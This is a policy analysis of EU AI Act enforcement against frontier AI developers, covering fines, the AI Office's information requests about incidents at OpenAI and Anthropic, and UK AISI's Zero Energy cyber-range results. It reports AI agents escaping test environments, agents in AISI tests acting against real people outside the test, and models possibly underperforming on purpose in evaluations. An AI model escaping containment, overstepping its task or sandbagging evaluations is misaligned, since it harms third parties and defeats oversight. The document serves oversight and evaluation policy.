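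The EU courts have unlimited jurisdiction over the fine, so they can cancel, reduce or increase it. A provider that appeals therefore risks a larger fine, though the risk is small if its fine is already near the maximum.

For a large developer, losing access to the market would usually cost more than a fine. Suppose a company with €20 billion in turnover earns €5 billion of it in the EU, or about €13.7 million a day. If all its EU sales were banned, its lost revenue would exceed the maximum fine after 44 days. The company would lose less from a restriction on one model if customers could switch to another of its models.

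The Act is also vague about daily penalties for continued refusal. Article 101 and the implementing regulation both mention "periodic penalty payments", but neither clearly gives the Commission the power to impose them or sets an amount. A provider that keeps refusing access could face a second fine, but the Commission would need to bring new proceedings to impose it.

### The requests of August 2026

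The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Two other sources appear to describe the same round but give later dates, when the Commission spoke about the requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cited a spokesman on 26 August, and *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (AFP, 2026) reported a Commission statement of 1 September.

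Both news reports put the number of recipients at more than 30, and Borak says they are in the United States, Europe and Asia. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes a narrower group, "selected developers of the most advanced" models. These descriptions can both be right because, according to Mätzler, every recipient received questions about the duties of all general-purpose providers, and providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

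A spokesman told AFP that the requests dealt mostly with safety and copyright. Mätzler infers from them that the AI Office expects companies to have already checked whether their models are general-purpose and pose systemic risk, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. In November, according to ECO, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the questions to the largest companies also covered how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release.

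The Commission has not named the recipients. It also did not say whether they included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the article *More than 30 AI companies were covered*. Virkkunen's reference to the largest companies suggests that both were included. But Nemko Digital reports her saying that the requests left out some providers that had already been in close dialogue with the Commission, and that description could fit both companies.

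### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In October, the Commission asked the two companies directly about the incidents. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the demand on 9 October. According to Bloomberg, the Commission wanted more details of the breaches and asked whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

On Friday 6 November the AI Office sent further questions. Virkkunen said they covered how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices in response. The answers could show whether the companies had fixed the problem.

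| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 August | First formal requests, to more than 30 companies |
| By 9 October | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
| 6 November | Further questions to both |
| 24 November | The Commission has replies from both |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports plans for formal proceedings |

The French technology site KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests and that the Commission received their replies on 24 November. That count fits the October and November questions. If both companies also received the August questionnaire, each received three requests in total. Virkkunen had said in Lisbon that the AI Office was already analysing replies, but she was referring to replies to the August questionnaire.

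### From questions to formal proceedings

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, although it might wait until January. The sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would be one answer to the argument that the Act doesn't cover laboratory tests. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

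The two statements are compatible, since the Commission can plan proceedings without having opened them. But they do contradict some earlier coverage. In October Euronews, Constantin and Punto Informatico all wrote that the EU was investigating the companies. That was true in the everyday sense that officials were asking questions, but AFP correctly describes information requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. **As of 4 December, neither company was known to face formal proceedings or a fine.**

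Opening proceedings would show that the Commission is seriously considering a fine, but it would not be a finding that the companies broke the law. The Commission would gain no new ways to gather evidence, because it can already demand information and test models.

There is also no public evidence that the Commission has used its Article 92 power to evaluate models. Taken at face value, the December statement means that it had not evaluated OpenAI's or Anthropic's models by then. No report mentions an evaluation of any other provider's model, though the Commission could have started one confidentially.

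### Whether the Commission should move faster

Virkkunen has defended the gradual approach by saying that the first actions are always requests for information, although the Commission can also open investigations. Starting with requests makes sense because written answers are easy to obtain and help the AI Office decide which model to test and what to look for. Another reason for caution is that the first fine will almost certainly end up in court, where a defeat would weaken the Commission in every later case. Such a defeat is a real possibility because of the legal doubts about laboratory tests.

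Gentle enforcement may also encourage companies to keep sharing information. Mätzler found the AI Office very cooperative before August, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July incidents before they told the public. A company that expects a fine for every disclosure will disclose less. This argument was stronger before August, because the Commission can now fine companies for withholding information it requests.

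Google DeepMind and Anthropic want industry to take a larger role. They argue that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could reduce cybersecurity risks and prevent a "race to the bottom", according to Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. Both companies have an obvious interest in writing the rules. They are probably right that their engineers know the newest testing methods best, which is a reason for the AI Office to consult them but not to delay its own tests.

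The campaigners' open letter that Uuk summarises urges the Commission to go further and use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The time taken so far is one argument for doing so. The Commission received the replies on 24 November, 134 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By September, Anthropic had already moved from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. If each step takes this long, the Commission may often reach conclusions about models that hardly anyone still uses.

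The better argument for speed is that a developer can only report what it knows, and Virkkunen said that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. A third questionnaire can't uncover an escape the company never noticed, but an evaluation can show whether a model on sale in the EU still tries to leave its test environment.

The Commission has good reason to be slow with fines, because it must prove fault and could lose in court. An evaluation requires no proof of wrongdoing, and the AI Office can run one while other officials read the developer's replies. For a systemic-risk model already on the EU market, an evaluation also avoids most of the dispute over laboratory tests. The case for starting an evaluation now is therefore much stronger than the case for a quick fine. The main risk is that a superficial test will find nothing, which the developer could present as proof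 that its model is safe.

### Pressure from the United States

President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension. Bloomberg gives no reason for the possible delay until January. Pressure from Washington may have contributed, but the Commission may also need more time, since it had received the companies' replies only ten days earlier.

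The Commission has not backed down in public. In late August, Virkkunen wrote that it was "ready to take all necessary steps" to make companies comply, and stressed that the recipients of the first requests were across the world. In Lisbon, she pointed out that several US states were investigating too. These are reasonable answers to the charge of targeting US developers, since the same law and the same basic questions apply to European and Asian developers.

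The Commission will find it harder to answer the charge of anti-American bias if its first formal proceedings involve only two American companies. It could point out that both disclosed serious incidents, but Borak also mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models, and Virkkunen has said that other companies had incidents too. A public explanation of why the Commission opened some cases and not others would help show that nationality was not the reason.

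The Commission is also seeking an international agreement. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss worldwide AI rules with American lawmakers but expected slow progress, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Virkkunen is raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. These efforts do not require the Commission to pause enforcement, and it has not said that it will.

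A US order could directly obstruct enforcement. If the US government again barred an American developer from giving foreigners access to a model, the developer would argue that the Commission should not fine it for refusing access on its own government's orders. The AI Act has no exemption for this situation, so the Commission would have to decide whether to fine the developer anyway, and the EU courts would probably make the final decision.

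## Whether the EU has the people and tools to check developers' claims

The Commission can order a developer to give the Commission's testers access to a model, but this achieves little unless they can find what the developer missed. If a developer writes in its Model Report that its model cannot take over a well-defended company network, the AI Office needs staff who can design a realistic test of that claim, computing power to run it many times, and a secure facility that the model can't break out of. It also needs access to the model with and without its safeguards, and enough time before release to act on the result.

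The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research directorate of the British science ministry, is the obvious body to compare the EU with. In its latest large test, AISI examined almost exactly the claim in this example.

### The Zero Energy test

Zero Energy simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the American security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

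AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) explains that the Zero Energy network has stronger defences than an earlier test, The Last Ones, and that its designers did not plant a weakness for models to find. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* calls Zero Energy "a small, weakly defended company network", but that description belongs to The Last Ones, which Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed in April.

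The network has three separate parts, for the company's offices, system administrators and researchers. Each AI agent started on a computer with a network connection but no username or password. It had to recover the scrambled form of the main administrator's password in the research part, which would let it control the Windows machines there. AISI gave the agents only this goal, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

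| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short one further run of GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs rule out luck, but they don't prove that a model always succeeds, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate reaches down to about 74 per cent.

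The models also had a head start that AISI had not intended. An error in the router's settings let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the company's outward-facing servers. **The test therefore shows what the models can do when they start inside a network with no password, but not whether they can get in from outside.** GPT-5.6 Sol failed in what was apparently the same network, so the error alone doesn't explain the result. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

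The simulated company was also easier to attack than many real ones in some ways. It had automated protection on its machines but no security team to notice an intruder. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. Real companies also tend to use cloud services, which Zero Energy did not include. Peter Haigh, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre, warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

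AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. This is a fair description of the models' skill, because better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper could improve their performance. But a security team, which the test lacked, might have stopped them.

### What a regulator learns that a Model Report may not show

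A provider chooses most of the tests in its Model Report, and it may have trained the model on similar tasks. Zero Energy was new to the three models, and AISI ran them all in the same network. A supervisor can use such a test to compare companies as well as models, which is hard when each provider reports results on its own tasks. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, but it expects to test other developers' models too.

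An independent tester also keeps the full record of each run. AISI's staff could see that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier tests. A provider might summarise such a run as one more solved task, and the five sample outputs that the Code requires could easily fail to show how the model solved it.

AISI also learned that it had been wrong to predict that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Providers have to include similar forecasts in their Frameworks, and an assessor should be sceptical of them if the people who built the test could be this far off.

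The test did not contradict OpenAI's own assessment. Diario TI notes that the company already places both Astra models at the critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A contradiction would be more useful to the AI Office, but independent confirmation is also useful, because a supervisor can't tell an honest report from a careless one until someone has checked it.

### About 40 people for more than 30 companies

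In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Virkkunen gave these figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. However, The Next Web wrote that the office began enforcement in August with a team of 36.

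The two figures probably count different groups. A safety unit has work besides enforcement, such as developing tests, and an enforcement team needs lawyers, who may belong to another unit. Neither source makes clear how much the groups overlap, so it would be wrong to add the figures together or to conclude that the unit shrank over the summer. Either way, a little over a quarter of the AI Office works on the most advanced models.

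A staff of 40 is small for the job. The first information requests went to more than 30 companies, so the unit has little more than one person per company to read the answers. If five people spent five months building a test network like Zero Energy, an eighth of the staff would be unavailable for other work during that time. The next model might then solve the test at the first attempt, as happened in Britain, and the team would have to start building a harder one.

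Staff experience matters as much as staff numbers. In a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that AISI began by adapting public hacking puzzles, then switched to building its own networks because the puzzles were too simple and rarely included defenders' monitoring tools. The AI Office can follow AISI's conclusion, but its staff still have to learn how to build a working network.

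The Commission's plan for the AI Office includes a lead scientific adviser, whose job is to ensure that its model evaluations are scientifically sound. A good adviser would notice, for example, that a test gave a model too few attempts. But one person can't run a testing programme, and it's unclear what role, if any, the adviser has had in the 2026 inquiries.

The scientific panel can supply more expertise. Uuk names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as its chair and Nicolas Moës as its vice-chair. Panel members are not Commission employees, so even if the Commission appoints them to carry out an evaluation, the AI Office can't count on having them for months at a time.

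### Computing power and secure facilities

Computing power is probably the EU's smallest problem for tests of this kind. At the median cost per run, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs cost about $2,000 in total and GPT-6 Astra's 11 runs about $4,700. Tests with bigger budgets can reveal more. When AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, it allowed 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving at that limit. But even ten times the spending on Zero Energy would come to less than $70,000. The Commission would need many chips of its own only if it wanted to run a copy of a model, for instance to study its internal calculations.

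A secure facility is harder to provide, as AISI discovered. In the summer of 2026, it tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs, and gave the agents internet access because real attackers have it. In a few runs, agents took sustained action against real people outside the test. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time, and reassessed how it designs its tests. It ran Zero Energy with the internet switched off.

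An accident like this would damage the Commission even more, because it is questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that escaped from their tests. The Commission has not publicly described a facility of its own for testing dangerous models. ENISA's planned platform is meant for defensive uses of AI, not for checking compliance. The Joint Research Centre runs a platform that the Commission thinks it could upgrade for ENISA, so the EU institutions already have some of the engineering experience.

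### Access and time before release

AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so its results don't show whether the public versions would have refused the tasks. A supervisor needs access to the models both with and without those safeguards.

Outside evaluators rarely see more of a model than its answers. The Future of Life Institute (2026) cites METR's early tests of OpenAI's o3. METR warned that its setup could not reliably detect a model that underperformed on purpose, and it had too little information about the model to interpret the results properly. The Commission could demand what METR lacked, including the weights, so in principle it has better access than any other tester.

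| | AISI | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Depends on the developer's agreement | Can demand it under Article 92 |
| Known tests of frontier models | Several, some of them before release | None under Article 92 |
| Power to fine or restrict | None | Both |

**The Commission can fine developers, but it has not publicly used its right to access their models.** If it receives an unconvincing Model Report, it can threaten a fine, but it has no test results of its own to show where the report is wrong. AISI has access to models but cannot issue fines, so if it finds that a model is too dangerous to release, it can only warn the developer and the government.

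Neither body gets much time before release. AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model mid-month. Twelve runs of median length would take nearly eight days one after another, so AISI must have run several at once. A few days may be enough to find a dangerous ability, but they leave the developer hardly any time to build a new safeguard and have it tested. The AI Office usually has less time, since the Model Report isn't due until the day of release and the law is unclear about how far the Commission's power to evaluate models extends before then.

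### Contractors and the evaluation capacity planned for 2027

The AI Office has been buying outside help since before its powers began. In July 2025 it invited bids for €9 million of work on monitoring systemic risks from general-purpose models, with a deadline of 25 August (Werner, 2025, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*). The Capgemini-led consortium that is developing cyber tests for the office may have won its contract through this tender. The money has to cover very different dangers. If the office divided it equally among the four risks that the Code requires providers to assess, each would get €2.25 million. That could pay for a good set of tests, but hardly for a permanent team to replace the tests as models improve.

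The EU has also invited researchers to develop better evaluation methods through Horizon Europe, its research programme. Such projects may help in a few years, but they won't help officials decide whether to believe a report that arrives next month.

The Commission's main answer is a new EU evaluation capacity, which it expects to be operational in 2027. It will issue a call to set this up, and the work must cover cybersecurity. The new evaluators would measure what models can do, check whether safeguards work, and warn of new risks, including in biotechnology. The Commission's stated reason for the plan is that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU.

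The Action Plan's section on this capacity gives no budget or number of staff, so nobody can yet judge how the capacity will compare with AISI. The capacity also won't be ready for the cases the Commission is considering now. If it opened in January 2027 and needed as long as AISI did to build its first difficult network, that network would be ready in June.

The capacity is also supposed to serve both the AI Office, by supporting its supervision, and providers, by evaluating their models to help them comply with the Act. These two groups have different interests, and a provider could hire evaluators who later test the same model as the Commission's experts. The Commission could avoid this by keeping separate teams, or by barring anyone who has tested a model for its provider from testing it again for the AI Office.

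### Evaluators who depend on the companies they test

An evaluator can depend on a developer for money. Suppose a small testing firm earns 60 per cent of its income from one AI company. It could please that client without falsifying anything, by stopping after 20 attempts when the score is still rising or by describing a serious weakness in the safeguards as an area for improvement. An official who sees only the finished report would have trouble detecting either.

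This pressure probably affects some findings more than others. A developer may not mind a report that its model is very good at hacking, because security companies will want to buy the model. A report that ordinary users can get past the model's safeguards in an hour has no such benefit. The AI Office should therefore be most careful with favourable outside reports on safeguards.

AISI is publicly funded, but it still needs developers' cooperation to see models early, and it has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. If it published a harsh report, the developer could give it less time with the next model, or none. There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a finding for this reason, and its Zero Energy report did not play down the risks. But a supervisor's access to models should not depend on whether a developer is willing to accept critical findings.

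The Commission is working on criteria for independent evaluators under the Code. In June the AI Office invited experts to a workshop on the subject, provisionally scheduled for 15 July (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). Useful criteria would cover more than ownership and fees. They could require evaluators to disclose how much of their income comes from each developer, and require developers to let evaluators report directly to the AI Office. A stronger safeguard would be for developers to pay into a common fund from which the AI Office hires the evaluators, so that no company chooses its own.

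### Building expertise or borrowing it

In an open letter of November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about their compute use and evaluation results. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them. The signatories also asked the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed, and argued that their measures would benefit European companies.

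Verifying evaluation results is the easier of the two tasks. If a provider reports that its model solves 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, the AI Office can rerun 20 of them under the same conditions. If the model solves six or more, the reported figure is very hard to believe, because a model with a true success rate of 10 per cent would solve that many only about 1 per cent of the time. For this check, the office needs only the provider's tasks, the right version of the model and a few people who can run it.

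Compute is harder to verify, because most frontier developers train their models outside the EU and the Commission has no power to inspect their data centres there. The Commission can use electricity bills to check how long a developer's chips ran. Ten thousand chips that draw about one kilowatt each, including cooling, use roughly 7,200 megawatt-hours if they run continuously for a 30-day month. The bills can't show which model the chips were training, so the Commission would also need the developer's own logs.

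One argument for relying on others is that few people can do this work. AISI already has working test networks and years of experience, and private companies have their own tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the company's hard challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular and AISI used different methods, and both found a large improvement from one model to the next. The AI Office can learn this without building its own tests. If every government built its own version of the same test, they would compete for the same few specialists, and developers would have to support many similar evaluations.

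The EU can also use other organisations' results to correct its own estimates. In July, ENISA expected that models anyone can download might match the restricted ones within 9 to 12 months. AISI's measurements of cyber skills put recent open models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. The comparison is rough because ENISA made a forecast while AISI measured existing models, but it suggests that European defenders have less time than ENISA thought.

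However, relying on others has drawbacks that the EU can't remove. AISI chooses its tests for the British government, may have promised developers not to share some results, and loses access whenever a developer refuses it. A foreign government could also restrict what evaluators in its country share with the EU. And if the Commission restricted a model based on Zero Energy, OpenAI's lawyers would surely begin by citing the router error. Commission officials would then have to defend a test they hadn't designed or run.

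The signatories are therefore right that the EU needs its own capacity, but it doesn't need everything AISI has. A sensible minimum would be a permanent team that can rerun a provider's tests, repeat an outside evaluator's most important result, and tell when a score is misleading. The AI Office could hire others for the slow and expensive work of building new test networks. It could start before 2027 by asking OpenAI how the results in its Model Report for GPT-6.2 Astra compare with AISI's, and then repeating one of OpenAI's tests.
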